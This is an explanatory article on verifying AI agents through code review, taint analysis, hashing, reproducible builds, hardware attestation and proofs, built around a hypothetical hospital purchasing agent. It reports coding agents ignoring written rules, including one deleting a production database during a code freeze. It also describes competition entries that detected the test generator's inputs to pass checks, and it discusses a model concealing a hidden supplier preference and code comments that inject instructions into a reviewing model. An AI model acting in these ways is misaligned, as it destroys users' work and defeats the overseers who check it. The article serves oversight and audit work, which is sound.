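# Verifying AI systems through code inspection, sandboxed testing and interpretability

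## What does it mean to verify an AI system?

Verifying an AI system means checking whether a claim about it is true, using evidence that does not rest on the word of the company that built it. An inspector can gather such evidence by reading the system's code, testing its behaviour in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can act without affecting the outside world), or examining the internal workings of the trained model, a line of research called interpretability.

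*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading AI companies, distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, while evaluation measures or describes a system. For example, a benchmark score of 83 is an evaluation, and it can be used for verification only when someone has stated a claim that the score could support or refute.

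"Verify" has a stricter meaning in formal verification, where a person or a program proves mathematically that a system meets an exact specification for every input in a stated set. Most evidence about AI systems is weaker and only makes a claim more or less likely.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of verifying an AI system comes partly from software engineering. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, traces the research field of trustworthy computing to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report of the US National Academies. The field's strongest tool was formal verification. Wing writes the task as M ⊨ P, "M satisfies P", where M is a program and P is a property, for example that the program never deadlocks (its processes never get stuck waiting for each other forever). A proof covers every possible run. If the property does not hold, the attempt to prove it can produce a counterexample, which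 the programmer can use to find what to fix. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all use such methods.

This scheme is harder to apply to systems that learn from data, because they work with probabilities and have to handle inputs that nobody has seen yet. Wing therefore adds a term, giving D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data the system will encounter. Someone then has to write down D and check that it is right.

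The other source is arms control. No authority stands above states to enforce a treaty, so each state wants to see for itself whether the others comply. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) brought this thinking to AI, along with Ronald Reagan's "trust but verify", a proverb he had learned from his adviser Suzanne Massie. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, when AI companies were publishing ethics principles but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. It proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough to be false and open to evidence and argument. Its ten recommendations included outside audits, interpretability research and secure hardware. The report also acknowledged that narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones people care about, which is still a problem. For example, a score on one measure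 of safety is far easier to check than the claim that a system is safe.

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, is also the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which gives some idea of how far the programme has come. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company under audit. Brundage and colleagues judge that the best current practice is at the lowest level and that the upper two are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

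### Weights and scaffold

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the models at the centre of today's AI systems instead learn to do tasks from data. Such a model is a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a weight, which is its strength. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This happens over billions or trillions of examples. Further training rewards outputs that the developer wants and penalises others.

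Developers work this way because nobody knows how to write out the rules for, say, understanding an email. They choose the data and write the training program, but no one chooses the individual weights. The result is a very long list of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "do not pay twice". Wing crudely compares a trained network to a mass of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. When the network processes an input, it also computes intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the input while the weights stay the same.

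A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To act, it needs a scaffold, the ordinary program around it, which many papers call a harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes this as "Agent = Model + Harness". In *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, the scaffold includes everything in an agent that stays fixed and is not weights, including the written instructions sent to the model with every request. The scaffold and the model work in a loop. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the task. The model returns text that may include a request for a tool, such as a search or a payment. Code in the scaffold reads the tool request, runs the tool if the permissions allow it, and sends the result back to the model. Programmers write this code by hand because they know the rules it should follow and want them to hold every time.

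Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to order its gloves, syringes and drugs. The model has 70 billion parameters, or weights, which fill about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The scaffold has 5,000 lines of code. Instructions in plain English tell the model to compare prices and keep stocks above a minimum. Its tools let it search suppliers' catalogues, look up the stock database, send email and submit payments. Its permissions let it spend up to $10,000 on an order, and larger orders need a manager's approval. A programmer could read the whole scaffold in a few days. Reading the weights at one per second would take about 2,200 years, and the reader still wouldn't know how the agent evaluates suppliers.

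An inspector can examine the model once and almost ignore the scaffold on some measures, but safety appears to depend on both. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) paired nine models with five scaffolds and tested all 45 combinations on sorting scattered records into folders. The models' average scores spread over about 27 points out of 100, while each scaffold's average effect was less than one point. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold and found that the ranking of models by safety could change substantially from one scaffold to another. The likely reason for the difference is that sorting records depends mostly on how well the model understands them, whereas the harm an agent can do depends on which actions the scaffold allows.

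The same point is a reason not to rely on asking a model how it would behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model inside a scaffold receives a much larger and more complex stream of inputs than a model answering questions, so its answers are a poor guide to its actions as an agent. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. The effect of a scaffold is also hard to isolate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) put largely the same items to six models directly and through three scaffolds, but each scaffold had its own internal prompts, so any difference can be attributed only to the scaffold and its prompts together. For the hospital, the thing to verify is therefore its particular combination of model, scaffold and permissions.

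### Four kinds of claim

The company that sells the agent makes several claims about it. They differ in what it would take to settle them.

| Claim about the purchasing agent | Kind of claim | Where an inspector would look |
|---|---|---|
| The system running at the hospital is the one the inspector examined | Identity | The machine, and the files loaded on it |
| It can read a supplier's quotation and place a correct order | Presence | One successful demonstration |
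| It errs in fewer than one order in a thousand | Rate | A large sample of realistic orders |
| It cannot pay more than $10,000 without sign-off | Absence | The payment code and the account's permissions |
| It has no hidden preference for one supplier | Absence | The model's behaviour and its weights |

Everything else depends on the identity claim, because findings about one system don't help a hospital that runs a different one. The 2020 report raised the case of a cloud provider that saves money by running a less powerful model than it advertises. The problem can also arise without any cheating, because companies update models and scaffolds all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

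A presence claim is the easiest to establish. One correct order shows that the agent can place correct orders. A failure proves much less, because the tester may have given the agent poor instructions or the wrong tools. It is also easy to read too much into a presence claim. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol ran in the same scaffold and passed the same share of the competence tasks, 97.2%, so a hospital that had watched both do their ordinary work would have had no reason to prefer either. But their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

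To verify a rate claim, the inspector needs a sample that resembles the orders the hospital will really place, which correspond to Wing's D. An agent that errs once in two thousand routine orders for gloves may err much more often in a shortage, when suppliers substitute products and prices jump.

An absence claim covers every situation the system may meet. Sifakis (2026) points out in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that no finite number of passed tests can prove such a claim, though a single counterexample refutes it. Many statements that sound like reports of ability are absence claims. For example, a tester who tried and failed to get a working computer virus out of a model has not established that "the model cannot write a working computer virus." Absence claims are the hardest of the four kinds to verify, both in principle and in practice, but the hospital's two differ greatly in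 difficulty. The payment limit is easier to check because it depends on a few functions in the scaffold and the settings of a bank account, so an inspector can look for every path by which money leaves.

The hidden preference has no such location. Suppose the agent gives nine glove orders in ten to one supplier. It may favour that supplier, or the supplier may have the best gloves. Sifakis distinguishes behavioural properties, which observers can define by inputs and outputs alone, from cognitive properties, which concern the knowledge and reasoning behind a decision. If a system asserts that the Earth is flat, nobody can tell whether it is lying without finding out what it knows. Sifakis concludes that checking cognitive properties requires access to the internal process, or at least a justified inference about it. This is somewhat too strong for the supplier question, since an inspector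 can learn a good deal by varying prices and names and watching what the agent buys, although this only covers the variations the inspector thinks of.

All of this assumes that the claim being verified is exact. An agent that splits a $15,000 order into two payments of $7,500 makes no payment above the limit, but it still breaks the rule if the limit applies to whole orders. The hospital should settle whether the rule covers payments or orders before it hires an inspector.

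### Levels of access

What an inspector can check also depends on what the company provides. The usual terms for this access come from software testing and computer security. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

With black-box access, the inspector can only send inputs to the system and see the outputs. At the hospital, this would mean a login to the purchasing agent and permission to give it trial orders. This access is enough to run test sets and to try by hand to provoke bad behaviour.

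White-box access lets an inspector read a model's weights, record its activations, and run experiments on both. The inspector can attack the model by calculating which change to an input would push the output furthest in a chosen direction, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. The inspector can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, perhaps to see whether a dormant ability comes back. Most interpretability research needs white-box access. There are many intermediate levels of access, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Casper and colleagues highlight "de facto white-box" access, in which the inspector can run any analysis on the model through a controlled channel but cannot copy the weights. Companies that fear theft may find this easier to accept.

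Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built the system and how customers use it, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. It is separate from the other two kinds of access. An inspector who had all 70 billion weights still could not read the hospital's payment code, which is in the scaffold, or see whether the training data included one supplier's marketing. People disagree about how much of this access an audit needs.

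### What a passed check is worth

Suppose the inspector has access, runs a check, and the agent passes. How much more should the hospital trust it? *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* asks for confidence in proportion to the evidence, and probability theory gives that phrase an exact meaning. Write T for "the system is as claimed", U for "it is not", and E for the result of the check. Bayes' rule then reads:

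P(T | E) / P(U | E) = [P(T) / P(U)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | U)]

The left side is the odds that the system is as claimed, given the result. These equal the odds before the result multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A pass therefore raises the odds only to the extent that an untrustworthy system would have been more likely to fail.

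For the error rate, assume for simplicity that the agent errs either in one order in 2,000, which meets the claim, or in one order in 500, which breaks it, and that the hospital starts out 80% confident in the better figure (odds of 4 to 1). The inspector runs 100 trial orders and finds no mistakes. The better agent would pass such a trial 95% of the time and the worse one 82% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.82, or about 1.16, which raises the hospital's confidence from 80% to 82%. A check that good systems passed 95% of the time and bad ones only 5% of the time would have raised it to nearly 99%.

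The same weak trial would have been more informative if it had gone badly, because one or more mistakes in the 100 orders would have lowered the hospital's confidence from 80% to about 52%.

Some checks have a likelihood ratio close to one, however large they are. Suppose the inspector asks the agent a thousand times whether it favours a supplier. An agent with no preference will deny it, and so will an agent that training has given both a preference and a habit of concealing it. The thousand denials therefore barely change the odds that the agent has a preference.

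The hard part of the calculation is usually P(E | U), the chance that a bad system passes. An inspector can estimate it for the payment limit by thinking about the code. If the line that compares the amount with $10,000 is missing, someone who reads that function carefully will probably notice. This kind of reasoning isn't available for the hidden preference, so researchers have to build models that they know have hidden preferences, run the check on them, and count how many pass.

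## What can an inspector learn from reading the code?

An inspector can confirm a claim by reading the code if the claim holds whatever the model outputs. The purchasing agent's payment limit can meet this condition, because the model's payment requests pass through ordinary code before they reach the bank. Reading the code can't confirm that the agent has no favourite supplier, because the model picks the supplier.

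### What there is to read

The scaffold is only part of the material. A complete set for the purchasing agent would look like this:

| Material | What it contains | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The loop that calls the model, and the tools | Every route by which money can leave the account |
| System instructions | The plain-English text that goes to the model with each request | Whether the vendor told the agent to favour a supplier |
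| Permission settings | Rules about which tools may run and when a person must approve | Who can approve a $12,000 order, and who can change the rule |
| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and runs the model | Which weights it loads, and whether it switches to a cheaper model at busy times |
| Training code | The program that adjusted the weights | The stages of training and the data used in each |
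| Reward functions | The code that scored the model's outputs during training | Whether low prices, speed or a particular supplier earned points |
| Data pipelines | The code that collected, filtered and mixed the training data | Whether a supplier's brochures went in |
| Dependencies | Outside software that the rest relies on | Whether a flaw in someone else's package exposes the bank key |

The vendor may have written only the scaffold and rented the model from a larger developer. The training code, reward functions and data pipelines then belong to that developer, which may refuse to show them.

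The amount of code an inspector has to read varies enormously between agents. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming, and found scaffolds ranging from about 100 lines to about a million. They divide a scaffold into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, permissions, the coordination of several agents, and extensions. An inspector can use this list to check that they have read every part.

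### Instructions and permissions

The system instructions are the easiest of these materials to read and also to overrate. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, classes an instruction in a project file as a preference, a permission rule as a control, and a sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists users' reports of agents breaking written instructions. In one, Claude Code committed changes to a project whose rules forbade it. In another, it repeatedly edited infrastructure files despite more than 30 pages of rules and a requirement to ask first. These are individual complaints, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

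*Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) describes a more damaging case, in which a coding assistant on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, ignoring commands that its user had repeated eleven times in capitals. An inspector reading the assistant's permissions would have noticed that it had direct access to the database, though the instructions alone would have suggested that the database was safe.

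Developers have recently made this part of the inspector's job easier. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight agents from April and July 2026 and found that rules about behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration files. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a rule can allow a command, forbid it or require approval, and it can have its own test cases. A rule that allows `git status`, which only displays information, can include a test that it does not match `git push`, which sends changes to a server.

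But some permission decisions again depend on a model. Codex has a second model review actions that would otherwise need a user's approval, and OpenHands, an open-source agent, can have the model rate the risk of its own actions. An inspector can learn from the code that the scaffold uses a model this way, but not how the model will judge a given action.

### Manual review of the payment limit

For a claim like the payment limit, the reader starts at the place where money leaves and works backwards. Suppose that the relevant part of the scaffold, simplified, looks like this:

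```
choice = model(instructions, quotations, stock_levels)
pay(choice.order, choice.supplier, choice.amount)

function pay(order, supplier, amount):
    total = already_paid(order) + amount
    if total > 10000 and not manager_approved(order):
        stop
    bank_transfer(supplier, amount)
    record_payment(order, amount)
```

The reader first searches the whole scaffold for `bank_transfer` and finds that only `pay` calls it. Inside `pay`, the check comes before the transfer and uses the same amount that is sent to the bank. If the total for an order would exceed $10,000 and no manager has approved it, the function stops. This holds for any number the model puts in `choice.amount`, even if a dishonest supplier has manipulated the model into choosing it. The limit applies to the whole order because the code adds up earlier payments on it, so if the agent splits a $15,000 order into two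 equal payments, the second doesn't go through without approval.

The reader must then check what these lines rely on. `manager_approved` must read a record that the agent cannot write. If it only searches a mailbox for the word "approved", the agent could send the message itself. The function above accepts negative amounts, which would lower the running total, so the vendor should fix that. Two payments submitted at the same moment might both pass the check before the program records either one. The agent might also open a second order for the same goods. The agent's other tools must have no access to the bank key, because an agent that can run arbitrary commands could otherwise contact the bank without calling `pay`. A careful reader can settle all of these points from the code and the account settings, provided that this is the code that actually runs.

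The choice of supplier, however, comes from the model, which the scaffold calls in the first line. The vendor could swap in weights trained to always buy from one company without changing the code. An inspector would therefore read the same text whether or not the agent had a preference, so the likelihood ratio is one. Reading the code can only rule out causes of favouritism outside the model, such as an instruction that names a supplier or a catalogue search that always lists the same company first.

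Careful readers also make mistakes. Barbaste and colleagues acknowledge that the first edition of their study gave the wrong language for Codex's permission rules, and that their April audit of another agent left out a memory feature that was already there. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years although anyone could read the code. Those were honest errors, and a dishonest vendor could be harder to catch. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, such as miscounting votes.

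### Static analysis

Static analysis uses a program to examine code without running it. The kind most relevant to agents is taint analysis. It searches for untrusted input that flows into sensitive operations (*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, 2026). Taint analysis builds on older work on information flow, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces back to Dorothy Denning in 1976.

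The analyst first marks the sources, the places where untrusted data such as a supplier's email enters, and then the sinks, the operations that could do harm, such as `bank_transfer`. The tool traces the values used at each sink back through the code, one assignment at a time, to determine whether they could have come from a source. It also records any guard on the way, such as a check against a limit. A person then examines the paths that look dangerous.

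*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) shows why the path matters, using three agent tools that contain the same command-running operation. In the first, text from the agent goes straight into the command. In the second, the program overwrites that text with a fixed value before the command runs. In the third, the text does reach the command, but the program checks it against a list of allowed values. A search for risky operations would report all three alike.

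Cui ran an analyser of this kind on 67 public repositories of agent software, with 37,542 source files. It took 51 minutes on a laptop and found 23,866 sensitive operations. For 41% of them, it found evidence of a path by which data from the agent or from outside could influence the operation, and for 13% it found a possible guard. Neither figure measures how many operations are unsafe. Where the tool found no path, it may have missed one, because it follows values only within a small stretch of code. It found a path for 84% of the operations that write files but only 11% of calls to external tools, and a payment through a bank's service is probably more like the second group. The guards it found may also not work. By Rice's theorem, no tool can answer such questions correctly for every program, so some of these errors will remain. Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled conditions.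 One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities.

An agent's actions are also hard to trace back to its inputs, because the inputs pass through the model. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to run a certain tool if an email mentions the word "urgent". The email then affects what the agent does, although none of its text appears in the action. A supplier could similarly influence an order by writing in a quotation that a competitor had recalled its gloves. The resulting order would contain a supplier's name and an amount, but none of the text that caused it.

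An analyst can respond by assuming that everything the model has read may influence everything it produces. This assumption flags almost every action, so it can't show why the agent chose a supplier. But it doesn't weaken the check on the payment limit, which already allows for the worst output the model could produce.

### Dependency review

The purchasing agent's 5,000 lines also call packages that other people wrote, and the same line of code can behave differently with another version of a package. To review these dependencies, an inspector lists every package with its exact version, including the packages that those packages need. The inspector then compares the list with public databases of known flaws, checks that each package came from its real publisher, and looks at what each one can do once installed.

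For agents, the list of dependencies should include plugins, outside tool services and the model itself. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that a plugin can start background processes and replace the main system prompt as soon as a user enables it. If the hospital's agent had such a plugin, the instructions that the inspector read might not be the ones the model receives. Similarly, if a contract lets the vendor use the "latest" version of a model, the most important dependency can change without any change to the code.

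### What training code and rewards reveal

Training code and reward functions show what the developer encouraged. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give an example from Facebook. Around 2017, one of its News Feed objectives weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. Only in 2019 did the company's data scientists find that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it. An auditor could have seen the weighting in the code and asked about it, but predicting its effect on misinformation would have required more evidence than the code.

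For the purchasing agent, the most valuable find would be a line in the reward function that adds points for buying from a particular company. Such a line would be strong evidence that the agent prefers that company, while its absence would be much weaker evidence that the agent has no such preference.

Suppose the reward for each simulated order is 1 minus the ratio of the price paid to the lowest price available, a formula that doesn't mention any supplier. Suppose also that Supplier A was cheapest in 95 of every 100 simulated orders and 4% more expensive than the best offer in the other five. A model that learned to buy the cheapest gloves would score 0 on every order. A model that learned to always buy from Supplier A would score 0 on 95 orders and −0.04 on five, an average of −0.002, so training would barely distinguish between the two. If Supplier A raised its prices above its competitors'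 after the hospital installed the agent, the second model would keep buying from it, while the first would switch to a cheaper supplier.

An inspector who also had the data pipeline could notice how often Supplier A was cheapest and suspect the problem, but could not tell from the pipeline which of the two rules the model had learned. Cen and Alur point out that one training procedure can produce many different models, depending on the data, the starting weights and other choices, and that these models may not behave alike. One set of training data can also produce many different models. They conclude that only access to the trained model gives evidence about the particular model that people will use. In many systems, even the reward function is partly unreadable, because developers use a second trained model to score the outputs of the first.

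### Is disclosure necessary, and is it enough?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the decision process is fair. The paper was a reply to legal scholars, who had long asked for more openness about the programs that governments and companies use to approve loans or select taxpayers for audit. Publishing the code was an obvious way to provide that openness.

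"Accountable Algorithms" argues that reading the code is insufficient because even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from it. People may also still doubt that an agency applied the published rule in their own case, particularly if chance plays a part. In a visa lottery, for example, code that draws names at random could produce any set of winners, so the results can't show whether the agency used it. Machine learning makes the problem worse because the code shows the learning method but not the rule the system learned from the data.

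They considered disclosure unnecessary because cryptography offers other ways to check. An agency can publish a commitment, a value computed from its secret rule that would no longer match if the agency changed the rule. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a decision followed the committed rule without revealing the rule. Secrecy can be legitimate because tax cheats who could read the audit rule would know how to avoid an audit.

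A New York case is good evidence that disclosing code is sometimes necessary in practice. The city's crime laboratory used a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017 to estimate whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixed sample. For years it refused to let defence experts see the code. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that after a federal judge ordered access in 2016, the experts found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the genetic data, including data that could have helped a defendant. The laboratory had added the function without telling the state commission that had approved the program, and an official maintained in 2017 that the change did not affect the method. The judge later made the code public, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York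 Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

Reading the code had revealed the function, but Matthews and colleagues had to run experiments to measure its harm. They ran the program with and without the function on the laboratory's own validation samples. The function discarded data in 104 of 439 samples (24%) and shifted results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

Cryptography would have solved only part of this problem. If the laboratory had committed to the approved version, outsiders could have discovered that it later ran a different one. But if it had committed to the altered version, it could have proved that it applied the same rule to every defendant, even though the rule was faulty. Kroll and colleagues accept that their tools can show that an authority applied its rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one. They also say that the tools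 work far better when developers build them in from the start, which New York's laboratory had not done.

Other critics defended auditing outcomes, arguing that discrimination often comes from social conditions that no reading of the code would detect. Cen and Alur likewise treat the ability to query the trained model as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Neither position undermines the 2016 argument's claim that source code is insufficient evidence, which has held up well for AI systems. Kroll, the lead author, also warned against drawing too pessimistic a conclusion from that argument, writing in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. This view is easier to accept for a scaffold than for a trained model.

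### A competition whose tests the entries recognised

In the summer of 2026, the programming community GPU MODE held competitions to write fast numerical routines for graphics processors. One task was QR factorisation, a standard step in solving systems of equations. It writes a matrix A as the product of a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one, and a matrix R, which has only zeros below its diagonal. The organisers invited people to enter with their AI agents, and some participants reported using agents to build their entries.

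Computers round numbers, so the factors are never exact. For a matrix with n rows and columns, the organisers' checker required

‖R − QᵀA‖₁ ≤ 20nε‖A‖₁ and ‖QᵀQ − I‖₁ ≤ 100nε,

where ‖·‖₁ measures the size of a matrix and ε is 2⁻²³, the precision of the number format. The first condition limits how far the factors are from reproducing A, and the second how far Q is from having perpendicular columns of length one. In the second QR round, each entry had to pass 22 test cases and then 12 more that also counted for speed. The winner ran 107 times faster than the baseline, which calls the routine of the chip maker NVIDIA.

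In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited the five fastest entries that November. They used the organisers' checker and input generator, and the same model of processor. They generated 1,050 test cases by combining the seven matrix shapes in the scored tests with ten matrix families, five settings for numerical difficulty and three random seeds. As controls, they also ran the baseline and a version of it that they had deliberately made less precise.

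| Entry | Failures on the 12 scored cases | Failures on the 1,050 audit cases | Families with failures, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0 | 155 | 9 |
| 2nd place | 0 | 46 | 2 |
| 3rd place | 0 | 327 | 9 |
| 4th place | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5th place | 0 | 357 | 10 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline with reduced precision | 8 | 619 | 10 |

All five entries had passed every official test but failed the audit. The winning entry returned infinite or undefined values for every rank-deficient matrix (one whose columns are not linearly independent) at three of the seven sizes. The fourth-placed entry used a standard routine for some inputs and its own fast methods for others, and all three of its failures came from the fast methods. The auditors did not repeat the QR failures in a fresh environment, but the baseline had no failures, so a fault in their setup is an unlikely explanation.

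The source code showed how some entries had become so fast. Four of the five checked whether an input looked like one of the test generator's constructions and, if so, used a special method. When the matrices had 1,024 columns, one entry inspected four matrices from the batch. If those four matched the generator's recipe for nearly rank-deficient matrices, it processed only 768 of the columns. Special methods for special inputs are common in legitimate numerical software, but these depended on how a particular test generator built its inputs.

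Someone who could only run the official tests would not have detected this, but a reader of the code could find the branch and then choose inputs that just miss its condition. The fifth entry had no such code and also failed the audit, so an inspector who searched only for signs of gaming would have missed its errors. The hospital's inspector should likewise look for any branch in the scaffold that treats trial orders differently from real ones. Reading the scaffold would not reveal the difference in treatment if the model itself had learned it.

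### When AI writes the code

Fountoulakis and colleagues note that for over five decades, people trusted numerical software mainly because experts had written and reviewed it. Coding agents now produce such software far faster than an expert can review it. One participant in the QR competition used an agent to make more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks, and another ran nearly 2,000 experiments in fifteen days. Both said QR was new to them.

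*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) describes the same strain in software engineering generally. It argues that people cannot feasibly inspect everything agents write, and that requiring them to try would lead to overload, fatigue and a review bottleneck. Static analysis only partly relieves this. Cui's tool found its 23,866 operations in less than an hour, but a person spending five minutes on each would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

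Inspectors could have AI review the code too. For the purchasing agent, an inspector could give a reviewing model the scaffold and the claim about the payment limit, and ask it to list every path from the output of the agent's model to the bank. The reviewing model could then write a test that tries to break the limit along each path, and the inspector could run those tests on a copy of the system with a dummy bank account. This works well when the reviewing model finds a flaw, because a person can confirm it by repeating the test. If it finds nothing, the inspector needs to know how often it misses flaws of that kind, and can estimate this by planting some in the code and counting how many it misses.

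Researchers and programmers already divide the work this way. Cui had five models give a first opinion on 150 operations to help decide which needed attention, but accepted a case as established only after reproducing the behaviour. Fountoulakis and colleagues cite a change to LAPACK, a standard linear algebra library, that a contributor prepared with Claude Code and reviewed with Codex before it was added in October 2026. Using a different company's model for the review may help, though two models trained on much the same public code could miss the same errors. Comments in the material under review can also manipulate the reviewing model by giving it instructions.

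Aleti and colleagues propose that people inspect evidence about whether the code meets its requirements, what the agent assumed and where it was uncertain, instead of trying to read every output. They also propose that agents keep monitoring the code after release. This seems sensible for a team that works with an agent every day, but it is less suitable for an outside inspector, because the agent under inspection would supply much of the evidence.

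For the claims that matter most, the hospital can reduce the inspector's work by requiring the vendor to keep the payment function in a small, separate program that alone holds the bank key. AI agents could then rewrite the catalogue search every night, and the inspector would need to reread the payment program only when someone changed it.

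## Is the system that was inspected the one that runs?

The agent that handles the hospital's orders may not be the copy that the inspector examined. Suppose the inspector is certain that the inspected copy enforces the payment limit, is only 70% sure that the vendor runs that copy, and thinks any other version has a 50% chance of enforcing the limit. The hospital can then be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%, confident that the agent it uses enforces the limit, and reading more of the code can't raise that figure.

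The gap is widest when the vendor or another company hosts the model. Customers of a hosted model receive only text, so they can't tell which model wrote it, whether the provider rounded the weights more coarsely than advertised, or whether it cut the answer short (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that they can't check the hidden prompt or whether they got the amount of reasoning they paid for. The IT firm noze notes in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* that a log proves that a model was called, but not which weights served the call.

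### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the file on the vendor's server has the hash that the inspector recorded, the inspector can conclude that it is the same file. At a gigabyte per second, hashing the agent's 140 gigabytes of weights takes less than two and a half minutes.

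A matching hash doesn't show that the server is using the inspected file, because the vendor could hash the inspected weights and load others. The scaffold, instructions, permission settings and inference code also need their own hashes. If a hash doesn't match, something has changed, but the hash doesn't show how much. Saving the weights at one byte each instead of two changes the hash, and so does training the model to favour a supplier.

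### Reproducible builds

The inspector reads source code, but a computer runs the program that a compiler makes from it. A reproducible build lets anyone confirm that the program was compiled from that source. The vendor supplies the source, the exact versions of the compiler and every dependency, and a build procedure free of details that vary, such as timestamps. The inspector runs the procedure, which should produce the vendor's program bit for bit, and compares hashes to check. Most of the effort is the engineering work of removing the varying details.

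Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, pointed out in a 1984 lecture that a program built from clean source code can still be compromised, because the tools that build it may be compromised. A reproducible build doesn't help if everyone uses the same compromised compiler. One standard remedy is to use a second, unrelated compiler to build the first compiler from its source, have the result compile that source again, and check that the output matches the original compiler bit for bit. Another is to build the whole chain of tools up from a program small enough for a person to read.

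These remedies work for the scaffold and the inference code. To rebuild the weights, the inspector would have to repeat the training.

### Attestation from trusted hardware

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software and weights are loaded on a machine. The chip holds a private key that software cannot read. As the machine starts, each stage hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip adds each hash m to a running record r:

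r ← H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The final r depends on every stage and on their order. To check the machine, the hospital sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with r. The hospital verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares r with the value the inspector calculated from a reproducible build. The random number stops the vendor from replaying an old reply.

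Weights usually load after the machine has started, so the measured program has to hash them itself and refuse any that don't match the inspected weights. The program must also hold the key to the hospital's encrypted connection. Otherwise the vendor could show the hospital a machine running the inspected system and send the hospital's orders to a different machine.

Attestation adds little computation, because the chip only signs a few hashes. Companies already use it. According to noze, Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after its attestation matches reference values; Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs sketched a similar design in June 2025, in which a key server releases keys only to machines whose measurements match.

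The hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume nobody has tampered with the chip. NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 processor excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its protection. This exclusion matters most when the vendor owns the machine, because the company under inspection then has the chip in its own building.

### Proofs that an output came from a committed model

With a cryptographic proof, the hospital doesn't have to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights W. For a prompt x and a random seed r, which determines how the model picks among likely words, it then proves that the reply y satisfies

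y = F(W, x, r),

where F is the exact calculation the model performs. The proving program expresses every step of F as equations between polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false step almost certainly fails the test. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it keeps the weights secret.

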